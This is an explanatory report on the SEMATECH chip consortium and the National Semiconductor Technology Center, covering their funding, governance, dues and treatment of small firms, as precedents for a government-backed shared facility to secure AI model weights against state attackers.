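# SEMATECH and the National Semiconductor Technology Center as precedents for shared secure AI compute

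## What are SEMATECH and the National Semiconductor Technology Center, and why do they matter for AI compute?

SEMATECH and the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) are American research consortia for semiconductors, the chips inside computers, phones and weapons. A consortium is an organisation through which several firms, often competitors, pay for and direct shared work. The federal government put up much of the money for both, and the aim was to give companies research facilities that most of them could not afford alone. The two are now of interest outside the chip industry because most developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could not afford a computing centre able to keep the most capable foreign spies away from an advanced AI model.

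Several US semiconductor and computer companies formed SEMATECH in August 1987, after Japanese chipmakers had taken much of their market. It researched chip manufacturing, and its charter barred it from making chips for sale. The Defense Department, through its research agency DARPA, contributed up to half of the budget, at first about $100 million a year, because American weapons depended on advanced chips. SEMATECH's members held about 80 percent of US chipmaking capacity, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *Implementing the CHIPS Act* that a research centre in Albany, New York, eventually absorbed the consortium.

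In a defence act for fiscal year 2021, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to set up the NSTC to conduct research and prototyping, support start-ups and provide training. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for the centre and related research programmes. The department awarded $7.4 billion to a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the centre, but cancelled the award in August 2025. It now intends to operate the centre itself, but GAO found in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) that, by August 2026, the department had not worked out in detail how to meet the law's requirements.

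### Why chip research needs a fab

A chip is a piece of material, usually silicon and generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of tiny components that control the flow of electric current. Companies produce chips in three stages. In the first, design, engineers use specialised software to work out which components the chip needs and how to connect them. They produce a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip. A design firm needs skilled people and expensive software but no factory, and many design firms pay another company to make their chips.

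Manufacturing takes place in a fab, a factory or laboratory line that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. For each layer of the chip, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, another projects a pattern onto the film, and others etch material away or add new material where the pattern allows. Printing patterns with light is called lithography, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength permits very thin lines. In the last stage, machines cut the wafer into separate chips, test them and package each one in a casing that protects it and connects it to the rest of a device.

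A new material or machine can perform well by itself and still spoil chips when combined with the other steps in production. Commercial success depends on yield, the percentage of chips that meet their specifications, and researchers can measure yield only on a line that produces chips. In 1992, US chipmakers were about to match their Japanese rivals in equipment capability, but the research firm VLSI Research expected Japanese costs per chip to stay lower because Japanese fabs had higher yields.

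Anyone who wants to improve leading-edge manufacturing therefore needs something close to a leading-edge line, and the tools for one are very expensive. Natcast committed $825 million to a single shared facility for research on EUV lithography. Large firms also share development costs. In 1992 IBM joined Toshiba of Japan and Siemens of Germany to develop one generation of memory chip. GAO attributed this and other international alliances partly to the expense of designing new chips and building new fabs, and partly to the wish to enter foreign markets.

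The research may not need a complete fab. SEMATECH's founders planned to test new machines on a full production line. According to CSIS, the staff later found that they could test one machine at a time and simulate the rest of the line, which gave equally accurate results 25 percent sooner. GAO concluded that a cheaper fab, built around individual machines or processes, might have been an alternative. A consortium's costs therefore depend partly on how much of a fab it chooses to build, and it can misjudge this at the start.

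### Sharing a fixed cost

Much of the cost of a research fab is fixed, regardless of how much the fab produces or how many firms use it. By 1992, SEMATECH was using only about 60 percent of its fab's capacity, but the fab had cost as much to build as if it were fully used.

Fixed costs are what make sharing attractive, and the arithmetic is short. Let F be the fixed cost of a facility for a year, n the number of firms that split it equally, and v the further cost that each firm causes by its own use, such as its wafers, its chemicals and the time of its engineers. Each firm then pays

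F/n + v

Suppose that the fixed cost F is $1 billion and that v, which each firm pays however many join, is $20 million. A firm on its own pays $1.02 billion. Ten firms pay $120 million each, or $70 million each if the government covers half of the fixed cost. If the government then stops paying, each firm's bill returns to $120 million, and if five firms leave because of the increase, the remaining five owe $220 million each. A shared facility can collapse this way after a funding cut that looked bearable at first.

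An equal split also burdens small firms more than large ones. A $120 million share is 1.2 percent of revenue for a chipmaker with $10 billion in yearly sales, but more than the entire revenue of one with $100 million. Economists call this an entry barrier, meaning a cost or condition that keeps new firms out of an industry but that established firms have already met or can easily bear. Even SEMATECH's minimum dues of $1 million a year had some of this effect, since most of the ten nonmember chipmakers GAO interviewed said they were too small to pay.

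Rivals can usually agree to collaborate on precompetitive research, meaning work whose results they are willing to share because each still competes on its own products. For example, two chipmakers might jointly investigate why an etching machine keeps breaking down without ever showing each other a chip design. What companies keep secret is partly a matter of habit. Once SEMATECH's members began to talk, many discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

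Some of the benefit of shared research goes to firms that never joined. If SEMATECH helped a toolmaker improve a machine, a chipmaker outside the consortium could buy the better machine too. These benefits to firms that did not pay for the research are called spillovers. They are an argument for public money, since a private firm has little reason to pay for gains that go to its competitors. They also encourage free riding, in which a chipmaker skips the dues and waits for the improved machine to come on sale. The president of VLSI Research warned that SEMATECH would have this problem unless its members got something that outsiders did not.

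The ten nonmembers generally reported slight benefits at most, so they did not seem to be free-riding successfully, although five of their executives thought that SEMATECH was improving the position of the US industry to a moderate extent or more. Ten interviews are thin evidence, and a small firm that buys a better machine may not know that SEMATECH contributed to it. Still, the answers point to a tension in any such consortium. Reserving results for members means that taxpayers subsidise research only those firms can use, but if the consortium shares everything, members may see little reason to pay.

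Incumbent capture occurs when established firms control a shared programme's agenda, membership or terms, so that they get most of its benefits. SEMATECH's critics raised a similar concern when they objected that its members were among the largest US chipmakers and that many of its contracts went to large suppliers. Those facts do not prove capture. GAO wanted companies to lead this kind of consortium because it thought they knew their own manufacturing weaknesses best. But firms that know enough to set a useful agenda can also set one that suits themselves.

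### The question for AI compute

The core of a trained AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model, potentially without any of the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models with private weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes them attractive to thieves from amateur hackers to governments. According to the report, there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025.

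RAND, an American research institute, has published a scale of five security levels for protecting AI model weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, and level 5 should plausibly withstand the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years on the task and up to $1 billion. Leading developers are well short of level 5. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* cited security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. In its own risk report in August, however, Anthropic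 had placed state attackers with novel methods outside the scope of its current safeguards.

Much of what level 5 requires has to be built or organised years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a network with no outside connections, shielded buildings with controlled entrances, tamper-resistant AI processors, and demanding staff vetting and monitoring. A good part of this would cost about the same for one developer as for six. The expense also depends more on the attacker's skill than on the developer's size, so a start-up with a model worth stealing needs much the same protection as a large company. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that overly strict security standards may favour well-resourced companies and make it harder for smaller ones to enter the market. The sums are large even by the standards of the chip industry. In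 *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects full-scale facilities to need tens of billions of dollars and doubts that anyone will build a highly secure AI data centre without government support.

The claim that the cost is largely fixed is an inference from these requirements, since none of these sources breaks the cost down, and there is at least one important exception. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows the safety practices of AI companies, considers level 5 very costly, especially because it would slow development. Each developer would bear its own delay, so delay belongs to v in the formula. Computing time does too, because a processor running one developer's model is not available for another's. Sharing could divide the cost of the walls and guards among developers, but would reduce the other costs much less.

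Shared secure compute would be a government-backed facility where several AI developers train or run models under common, strong protection against theft. It could give that protection to developers that cannot pay for it alone. Nevo finds no existing facility that can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states, so there is no direct precedent to study. SEMATECH and the NSTC are indirect precedents, because in both cases the US government paid for rivals to share costly facilities and gave national security as a reason. The parts of their history most relevant to AI are which firms got access, what the shared work achieved, and whether the funding lasted.

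## How did SEMATECH work, and who paid for it?

### Why rival chipmakers joined forces

American merchant chipmakers, which make chips mainly for sale, saw their share of the world market fall from 57 percent in 1981 to 43 percent in 1986, and Japanese companies gained the most from the decline. By 1986 only two American merchant firms still made DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, and the merchant chipmakers together lost an estimated $2 billion in the slump of 1985 and 1986. Mayer (1989), in *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects*, notes that Japanese chipmakers also lost heavily, but they kept their plants running, priced aggressively and came out stronger. From 1982 to 1986 they spent more than 30 percent of their sales revenue on capital investment, about twice the American rate.

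American firms' main weakness was manufacturing. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, compared them with Japanese firms at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. American firms got 80 to 90 percent of their wafers to the end of the production line, against 98 percent in Japan, and Japanese plants with the same machines turned out two to three times as many wafers in the same time. Moore thought American firms were doing an excellent job on the chips themselves. Because the weakness was in manufacturing, where research could be precompetitive, it was easier for the firms to cooperate.

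Japan also supplied the model for SEMATECH. In the late 1970s its chipmakers took part in joint research programmes called the VLSI projects, named after very-large-scale integration, the packing of very many components onto one chip. According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, people in both countries credited these projects with greatly improving Japanese producers' skills. American firms were wary of copying them because antitrust law made it risky for competitors to confer. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave registered research consortia a partial exemption.

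The argument for federal money came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department. In February 1987 one of its task forces compared 25 semiconductor products and processes. Japanese companies led in 12, American companies led in 5, and the two were roughly even in the other 8, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). The task force warned that the American decline would seriously impair weapons that relied on superior technology.

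Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor had already urged other executives to act together, and the industry's trade association had set up a task force in September 1986. Fourteen companies joined SEMATECH, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. They admitted only American firms and in 1988 turned away NEC, a Japanese chipmaker with a plant in the United States.

SEMATECH's aims were commercial, so the Defense Department was not an obvious sponsor. A former acting under secretary of commerce told GAO that only national security could justify federal participation, and that no other agency had enough money. Clark McFadden, who introduced the symposium session, thought it unlikely that the companies would have formed SEMATECH without the government, even without the antitrust problem. He thought federal participation made most firms feel they could not risk being left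 out.

### Who paid

The industry first proposed spending $1.5 billion over six years, according to *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), an analysis for Congress. The actual budget was about $200 million a year for five years. By law, federal, state and local governments together could pay no more than half of the research costs, and SEMATECH's accountant had to certify the members' contributions before each federal payment. By the end of 1991, the members had paid in $393.0 million and DARPA $370.3 million, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992).

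Texas also helped pay for SEMATECH, which invited every state to bid for its headquarters and chose Austin in January 1988. Mayer puts the value of the state, city and university incentives at $68 million over the life of the programme. The University of Texas provided the site, renovated an office building and partly converted a warehouse into a fab. This help counted towards the public half of the budget.

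A member's dues depended on its chip sales in the previous year or, if it mainly made electronic equipment, on its chip purchases. Dues generally ranged from $1 million to $15 million a year and were a heavier burden on small firms. Members committed to four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving. These terms gave SEMATECH a predictable income.

The 14 members paid $393.0 million over four years, an average of about $7 million a year each. Members and DARPA together paid in about $191 million a year, so the average member had access to a programme costing about 27 times its dues. Sharing the bill among members accounts for a factor of 14, and the federal contribution nearly doubles it. Webre cites an industry estimate that American chipmakers together spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on manufacturing research before SEMATECH, so a company paying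 $7 million a year could follow a programme nearly as large as the whole industry's previous effort.

The ratio measures what the research cost, which may differ greatly from its value to a particular firm. A company gained little from a project on a machine it did not use, and it also had to spare engineers to bring results back from SEMATECH. The public share was also not exactly half, because five of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions had included some of their SEMATECH costs in overheads that they charged to federal contracts. Three gave figures, none above $2.4 million over several years, so the effect was probably small.

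Between 1988 and 1992 SEMATECH spent the following amounts, with 1992 as budgeted:

| Purpose | $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other capital costs | 214 | 22% |
| Factory supplies | 135 | 14% |
| Pay of employees and assignees | 185 | 19% |
| Outside research | 287 | 29% |
| Equipment for specific projects | 84 | 8% |
| Purchased services | 44 | 4% |
| Other costs | 41 | 4% |
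| Total | 990 | 100% |

Facilities and factory supplies together cost $349 million, almost as much as outside research and project equipment. SEMATECH's capital spending included $177 million to build the fab and a utility building and renovate the offices in 1988 and 1989, shortly before it changed its plans.

### Who decided and who did the work

SEMATECH was a nonprofit corporation. It was not allowed to sell chips, which kept it from competing with its members. Its by-laws also prohibited members from using it to discuss the development, marketing or pricing of their products.

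Every member had one vote on the board, regardless of its dues. SEMI/SEMATECH, an association of American equipment and materials suppliers, also had a vote. DARPA's programme manager attended but could not vote. The board set general policy and chose the chief executive. The first was Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel. An executive technical advisory board set research priorities, and 14 specialised boards usually met four times a year to review the technical work on subjects such as lithography and yield.

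DARPA influenced SEMATECH mainly through the annual operating plan, which required its approval. Before signing an agreement in May 1988, DARPA obtained promises of clearer milestones and of at least 20 percent of the budget for research outside the consortium. It then paid through grants, which CSIS considers important because a defence contract would typically have fixed the work and the milestones in advance. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA neither micromanaged the consortium nor pushed it towards military research. The officer had reason to be tactful because SEMATECH's budget depended on DARPA, but CSIS also describes the supervision as loose. In return for its funding, the Defense Department could use the technology in its own plants and pass it to contractors for defence work.

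Congress had intended a 12-member advisory council of officials and outside experts to serve as a further check. In November 1989, almost two years after Congress created it, the council had still not met, because the Secretary of Defense had not sent the President the names of its seven outside members. The council's first annual report, written by Mayer, a Commerce Department official, came out anyway and recommended continued funding at the same level.

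Member companies posted employees, called assignees, to Austin, typically for two years, and these assignees did much of the research. In 1991, 219 of SEMATECH's 716 workers were assignees, and they made up nearly 60 percent of the technical staff. The number from each company roughly followed its financial contribution and ranged from 2 to 38 in March 1991.

The assignees were also the main way results reached the members. For GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), auditors interviewed executives from seven of the 14 companies. Five said personal contact through assignees worked best, one preferred workshops and seminars, and one preferred written reports. The system worked only if companies sent good people. Companies that did so risked losing them, so SEMATECH agreed not to hire an assignee permanently without the employer's consent. One senior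 assignee said his company screened seven applicants for each one it sent to Austin for an interview.

According to CSIS, most of SEMATECH's borrowed staff had little experience managing budgets, and some promoted pet projects from their own companies that had little to do with SEMATECH's strategy. SEMATECH set up an investment council to restrain managers who were competing for control of contracts.

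### From the fab to the toolmakers

The first research plan had three phases, with lines on the chip of 0.8, then 0.5, then 0.35 microns (millionths of a metre). SEMATECH expected to match Japan in the second phase and overtake it in the third. It planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, largely on building and using its own fab. In the draft budget that Webre reproduces, outside contracts account for $39.3 million of the $235.8 million for 1989. SEMATECH built the fab in less than half the usual time, by Mayer's account, and in March 1989 completed the first chips made entirely there.

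It was unclear what SEMATECH's members would learn from the chips it made. SEMATECH needed existing production methods to start its line, so it borrowed one from AT&T for a type of fast memory chip and another from IBM for DRAMs. AT&T regarded its method as proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the details with the other members. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that the members would therefore gain nothing from further improvements in the yield of chips made with AT&T's method. Moore recalled that the members also disagreed about what they wanted from SEMATECH. Some had joined to receive the next generation of technology, and others wanted joint research on manufacturing. They also found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a line at full volume, which made little sense for a consortium that could not sell the chips.

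In an internal study early in 1989, SEMATECH found a more urgent problem. Its members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced fabs from American suppliers, and most of the rest from Japan. The American share of world lithography equipment sales had fallen from 71 percent in 1983 to 29 percent in 1988, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990). Most American toolmakers had annual sales of less than $20 million and struggled to pay for new generations of machines. If they failed, American chipmakers might lose access to some of the best tools.

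SEMATECH raised planned spending on outside research in 1990 from $84 million to $137 million, and by 1991 about 48 percent of its budget went outside, mostly to equipment and materials suppliers. It gave up part of its DRAM production and all its work on testing, assembling and packaging finished chips, which left its fab partly idle in 1992. By April 1992 it had announced 30 joint contracts to develop new technology and 13 to improve existing equipment. In some projects, members tested the machines on their own production lines, giving toolmakers the high-volume trial that the Austin fab could not provide.

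The change left SEMATECH with machines it no longer needed, because it could not cancel all its orders. It had paid $1.5 million for one tool that deposited material on wafers, and recovered $610,000 by leasing and then selling it to IBM. It sold a $500,000 memory tester for $105,000.

Harris and LSI Logic told GAO they had not received the returns they expected from SEMATECH, because they had wanted help with yields and costs more than they wanted new equipment. LSI Logic left in 1992. Six members reported they were at least breaking even overall, and two more said they had first done so in 1991. These are the companies' own estimates, and one member pointed out that benefits such as better relations with suppliers were hard to quantify.

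Executives at 28 of the 31 supplier companies in GAO's 1990 survey supported SEMATECH's efforts, but 16 were uncertain whether the consortium would significantly strengthen their industry. Suppliers wanted the consortium's members to treat them differently. American chipmakers had usually kept toolmakers at a distance, partly to protect their designs, and three suppliers said that Japanese customers gave them better information about how their machines performed. In June 1990 the members agreed to share plans and performance data with their main suppliers and to support those suppliers' development work. Two years later, executives at 23 of 26 suppliers told GAO that relations had improved.

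### The failure of GCA

SEMATECH's largest research effort was in lithography, on which it spent $145 million between 1988 and 1992. Most of this went into work with two American makers of steppers, the machines that project a circuit pattern onto one small area of a wafer, then move to the next area and repeat. By 1991 Japanese companies controlled more than 80 percent of the world market for steppers.

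One of the two was GCA of Massachusetts, which had lost much of its market to Nikon of Japan. General Signal, an American conglomerate, had agreed to buy the company in 1988 for $70 million to $80 million, Tech Monitor reported. SEMATECH bought 14 of GCA's existing steppers, placed them in four members' fabs and used the results to help GCA design a new model, the XLS.

In early 1991 the XLS was behind schedule and had problems with its lens. The seven executives GAO interviewed were unsure that either stepper maker would sell enough machines to compete. Three feared GCA would miss the period when customers were choosing their next generation of equipment. Three others said the project had at least given GCA some chance of recovery, where it had none before.

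By mid-1992 the engineering had largely succeeded. GAO reported that both companies had introduced steppers that closed the technological gap with Japan. Digital Equipment planned to use GCA's machines in a new fab, and at least two other members had bought an advanced version to develop future production methods. But GCA lost about $7 million in the first nine months of the year, and General Signal decided to sell it, according to Tech Monitor. General Signal found no buyer and closed the business in May 1993, according to the chronology in *FAB / VOL. II*.

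CSIS puts SEMATECH's investment in GCA at $75 million and calls it perhaps the consortium's biggest failure. SEMATECH could fund a better machine and its trials, but a toolmaker needs repeat orders from many chipmakers to survive, and each chipmaker decided for itself what to buy. Chipmakers that have built their production around one supplier's steppers also have good reason to stay with that supplier, and Nikon had spent a decade winning customers by the time GCA's machines became competitive.

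### GAO's assessment in 1992

GAO reviewed SEMATECH's first five years in September 1992, before GCA closed. It concluded that the consortium had helped improve the industry's technological position and had worked well overall, mainly because the members ran it. They set its objectives, supplied most of its technical staff and paid at least half of its costs, so they had reason to care about the results.

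Senior executives from the member companies also monitored the work. In late 1990 the members judged that 17 of 57 active projects, including ten high-priority ones, were between two and five and a half months late. After the executives complained, SEMATECH listed each project's milestones in detail, removed a layer of management and cut the number of active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992.

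GAO gave much of the credit for greater efficiency to common standards, which SEMATECH could promote because its members had so much of the country's chipmaking capacity. One standard was a model for comparing the full cost of machines, including the price, running costs and the wafers they spoiled. At least eight members adopted it, and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software. Silicon Valley Group, the other stepper maker, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once for a different machine because several chipmakers had asked for their own modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, and the first ten subsystems became the standard version. This saved nine months, and a single customer could not easily have arranged such an agreement.

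GAO found that the original mission overstated what SEMATECH could do in five years on $200 million a year. SEMATECH had promised to restore American leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. It was on course to show that a company could make advanced chips with American equipment alone, but this would only match Japan in equipment. One member defended the aggressive goal as a way to motivate staff. GAO replied that such goals also created unrealistic expectations by which others would judge the consortium.

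GAO's other main criticism concerned SEMATECH's first plan. GAO thought that if SEMATECH had studied its suppliers carefully at the start, it would have funded them sooner and might have built a cheaper fab. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring future consortia to prepare an operating plan with milestones before they received federal money. SEMATECH's officials objected that this neglected the need for flexibility, citing their own change of course in 1989. GAO answered that a consortium could still revise its plan as conditions changed.

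Both had a point. Loose grants and a board of industry executives let SEMATECH change direction within about two years of its founding, which a fixed contract might have prevented. But the study that prompted the change relied mainly on asking 14 companies what equipment they planned to buy, and SEMATECH could have asked those companies before it built the fab.

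## Did SEMATECH serve large established firms at the expense of small ones?

SEMATECH planned its research around the needs of its 14 members, which were among the largest American chipmakers. A 1988 article from the American Institute of Physics mentioned an early complaint that SEMATECH would not do enough for small companies, even though they often led in innovation.

T. J. Rodgers, a prominent critic of SEMATECH, was chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor, a chipmaker founded in 1982. He testified to Congress against SEMATECH's funding in 1987. In a newspaper article, *Semiconductor Subsidies?*, Rodgers (2025) writes that SEMATECH's board set the dues too high for Cypress, and that SEMATECH kept new machines away from American companies that had not joined. He also opposed chip subsidies on principle, so lower dues would probably not have won him over.

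### The cost of joining

Members paid 1 percent of their yearly chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Companies with sales below $100 million therefore paid more than 1 percent, and those with sales above $1.5 billion paid less. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in their economic study of SEMATECH, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, that many people criticised this schedule as unfair to small firms.

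The table shows calculated dues for four companies. The last column is based on the assumption that each company spent 12.3 percent of its sales on research, the figure for merchant chipmakers in 1989.

| Yearly chip sales | Dues | Share of sales | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% | 41% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% | 8% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% | 8% |
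| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% | 2% |

To recover its dues, the smallest company needed SEMATECH to cut its costs by 5 percent of sales, while the largest needed a cut of only 0.3 percent. A better way of running a machine is worth more to a company with more machines, so the value of SEMATECH's research grew with a member's output, but dues stopped rising at $15 million. According to a 1992 report that Irwin and Klenow cite, Intel believed that better yields and efficiency had saved it $200 million to $300 million, in return for about $17 million a year. Five years at that rate would have cost Intel $85 million.

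The contribution schedule had some merit, since the largest members paid 15 times as much as the smallest but each member had one vote on the board. Irwin and Klenow also point out that a consortium needs to require contributions. SEMATECH's members were free to do their own research, so if they could have chosen what to pay, each would have been tempted to pay almost nothing and rely on the others.

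But the 1 percent rate already addressed that temptation. The $1 million minimum raised dues only for firms with sales under $100 million, and a firm that stayed out because of it paid SEMATECH nothing. The minimum made financial sense only if a small member would have cost SEMATECH more than 1 percent of that member's sales.

Members also had to send engineers to Austin for 6 to 30 months. Executives at many smaller firms, including Cypress, said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more. A company with ten process engineers would have lost a tenth of its expertise while one was away.

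Using the results was also expensive. In *SEMATECH 1990*, the advisory council's second annual report, Mayer (1990) cites Digital Equipment's policy of spending a dollar on bringing technology in-house for every dollar it put into a consortium. Under that policy, a company with $20 million in sales would have spent $1 million a year on SEMATECH and another $1 million on using its results, a tenth of its sales in total. Mayer thought the benefits would depend partly on whether members did related research of their own. Texas Instruments, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices were already building research facilities similar to SEMATECH's, but a small chipmaker could hardly have afforded one.

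The dues were a bigger obstacle for some small chipmakers than for others. A company with $100 million in sales paid the same rate as one with $1 billion, and Micron, which Mayer describes as comparatively tiny, was a founding member. But the minimum payment was a serious barrier to entry for companies with sales well below $100 million.

### The wait for new machines

SEMATECH's early contracts with toolmakers gave its members a one-year exclusive right to buy the resulting equipment, according to GAO. SEMATECH also licensed its own know-how only to members for the first two years. After that, other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty, according to Irwin and Klenow.

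Rodgers says he learned of the equipment clause when his engineers called from a trade show to say that an exhibitor had refused to let them see a new etching machine, which was in a private room. SEMATECH denied that it was keeping equipment secret. Later, according to Rodgers, a Texas county tax assessor sent him a copy of a contract that contained the clause and was signed by SEMATECH's chief operating officer.

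Rodgers published this account almost 40 years after the events, and his memory of SEMATECH is not always reliable. For example, he says that politics slowed the construction of its fab, although Mayer reported that construction took less than half the usual time. But GAO's description confirms that the clause existed.

Chipmakers doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years, so a firm that waited a year for a new machine lost half of that period. In a *Business Week* article that Mayer cites, a manager at Texas Instruments, which was a member of SEMATECH, said that a company had to reach the market within six months of the first firm to make any money on a generation of products.

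SEMATECH's members complained that several Japanese toolmakers had delayed delivery of advanced equipment to American firms by two years or more, and they supported American toolmakers partly to escape this dependence. Yet the members used SEMATECH's contracts to impose a similar but shorter delay on their smaller American competitors.

Defenders of the clause argued that it discouraged free riding, because a head start gave chipmakers a reason to pay dues instead of waiting for the improved machines. Irwin and Klenow reason that, if SEMATECH's purpose was to fund research that also benefited outsiders, it could not have kept its members without the head start and the government subsidy.

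But the one-year head start weakened the case for the subsidy, which rested partly on spillovers to other companies. SEMATECH's chairman, William Spencer, and a co-author made that case in 1993, writing that all American companies shared the equipment from its programmes. Their claim was more accurate than it would have been three years earlier, because SEMATECH had dropped the head start by then.

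Toolmakers did much to bring about the change. SEMATECH usually paid only 20 to 40 percent of a project's cost, so a toolmaker that accepted the clause gave up a year of sales to other customers on a machine it had largely paid for itself. Mayer reports that disputes over rights were one reason SEMATECH had signed only three contracts by the end of June 1989. SEMATECH then negotiated rights case by case, depending on how the partners split the costs and how strong the toolmaker was in its market. It signed 14 more contracts by the end of the year.

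In 1991 SEMATECH replaced the exclusive year with a right for members to order and receive new equipment first. Once a machine was ready for market, the toolmaker could sell it to anyone, including Japanese chipmakers. GAO attributes the change to the toolmakers' need to compete worldwide. Small American chipmakers had also protested, and they benefited from the new terms, but their protests alone probably would not have changed the contracts. SEMATECH also ended the two-year exclusive licence.

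Irwin and Klenow estimate that the new right still let members get equipment six to nine months before other firms. By the standard of the Texas Instruments manager, a lead that long could decide who made money. In practice, the advantage depended on supply, because members' priority mattered little if the toolmaker had enough machines for everyone.

The original clause probably affected few machines. SEMATECH had hardly any contracts before the second half of 1989, and it allowed about two years to develop and test a new machine, so most of the machines it paid for were not ready for sale when the clause ended. Improving an existing machine took less time, and Rodgers's etching machine may have been an improved model. The clause is good evidence of what the members wanted from SEMATECH but weaker evidence of damage to other chipmakers.

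### Who set the research agenda

The members had equal votes but different interests. According to a trade newsletter that Mayer cites, the Defense Department complained in 1988 that SEMATECH's first work plan reflected many members' interest in high-volume manufacturing. The market was moving towards specialised chips, often from small firms that worked closely with their customers. SEMATECH's planners then put more emphasis on flexible manufacturing, which lets a production line switch between products. In September 1992 GAO reported that this work was still in its early stages.

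SEMATECH's turn towards toolmakers in 1989 divided the members more sharply, because it suited the largest ones better. Mayer explains that they already had advanced production methods and mainly wanted to keep good American toolmakers in business, while smaller members had joined to get the production methods themselves. Mayer thought that some of the smaller members might be reconsidering whether membership was worth the cost. From December 1989, members could give the required two years' notice to leave.

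LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed in January 1993. (Flamm and Wang date all three departures to 1992, but GAO's September 1992 membership list shows only LSI Logic and Micron as having left.) According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. Mayer had expected smaller members to feel this loss.

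Micron had also licensed IBM's methods for making memory chips and planned to use them in a new fab in Idaho, so it had another source of the technology it wanted. It was the only member that did not respond to GAO's survey in early 1992, so the generally favourable answers leave out one of the companies with the most reason to complain.

There were other reasons for the change besides the wishes of large members. American toolmakers were losing ground, and SEMATECH could not afford both to support them and to run a complete high-volume production line. Such a line would also have needed advanced designs and production methods from the members, and Mayer was unsure they would have provided them. Firms with the best methods had the most to lose by sharing them, so their secrecy limited what smaller members could learn, whatever the board decided.

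SEMATECH's procedure was fairly open. It circulated its list of projects to all members for comment, and surveyed them before cutting back work on packaging and silicon materials. Some large companies became dissatisfied too. AT&T's chip business reserved the right to leave in 1994, according to press reports that Irwin and Klenow mention. Later, after new members joined, Motorola complained that SEMATECH's priorities had changed, and National Semiconductor left, Tech Monitor reported. Large members got more of what they wanted in 1989, but there is little sign that they forced the decision on the others.

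### The bar on foreign-owned firms

SEMATECH rejected the Japanese chipmaker NEC in 1988 under a rule that required members to be based in the United States and mainly owned and run by Americans. Irwin and Klenow say the rejected company was Hitachi's American subsidiary, but this is probably a mistake, since Tech Monitor named NEC at the time, and Flamm and Wang also name NEC.

NEC offered to contribute some of its production technology. Robert Noyce, SEMATECH's chief executive, answered that the consortium was meant to benefit American taxpayers and industry. Critics of this reply pointed out that Japan was ahead in the field SEMATECH wanted to improve, so NEC might have taught the consortium more than it learned.

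Excluding NEC did not in itself favour large American firms over small ones, and it may have protected both from a strong competitor. But the rule depended much more on who owned a company than on where it made its chips. Mayer notes that members could use SEMATECH's technology in foreign plants that were at least 51 percent American-owned. Under the original terms, a large member's factory in Europe or Asia could therefore use a new method two years before a small California company that had not joined.

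Members could also form partnerships with the Japanese companies that SEMATECH was meant to compete with, which caused friction inside the consortium. After Micron criticised a partnership between Texas Instruments and Hitachi early in 1989, the board reviewed how members protected SEMATECH's technology and was generally satisfied.

SEMATECH later lifted its bar on foreign companies for most countries. In 1998 a new subsidiary, International SEMATECH, admitted Hyundai of South Korea, TSMC of Taiwan and three European chipmakers, but did not invite Japanese companies, Semiconductor Digest reported.

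### Small toolmakers

Many small companies took part in SEMATECH through its suppliers' association, SEMI/SEMATECH. Of the association's 151 members in November 1988, 81 had annual sales of less than $5 million and only 17 had more than $50 million, according to Mayer. It still had 138 members in 1992. GAO counted equipment suppliers among the main beneficiaries of SEMATECH's work, so it is hard to argue that the consortium served only giant companies.

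The suppliers shared only one vote, however, and SEMATECH did not try to help them all. Mayer reports that it wanted one world-class American producer in each major category of equipment and would support a second only in special cases. In lithography it backed the stepper maker GCA, which belonged to a large conglomerate. A trade newspaper asked in 1990 whether this meant abandoning the few other American lithography suppliers, and SEMATECH's director of supplier relations replied that there was "no doubt about it".

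SEMATECH chose among toolmakers because it thought key parts of the American equipment market could support only one or a few strong companies. Spreading the money thinly might have saved none of them. It could also use part of a $15 million programme to invest in small toolmakers with promising technology. Still, a toolmaker that SEMATECH passed over had to compete against a rival backed by public money and 14 large potential customers.

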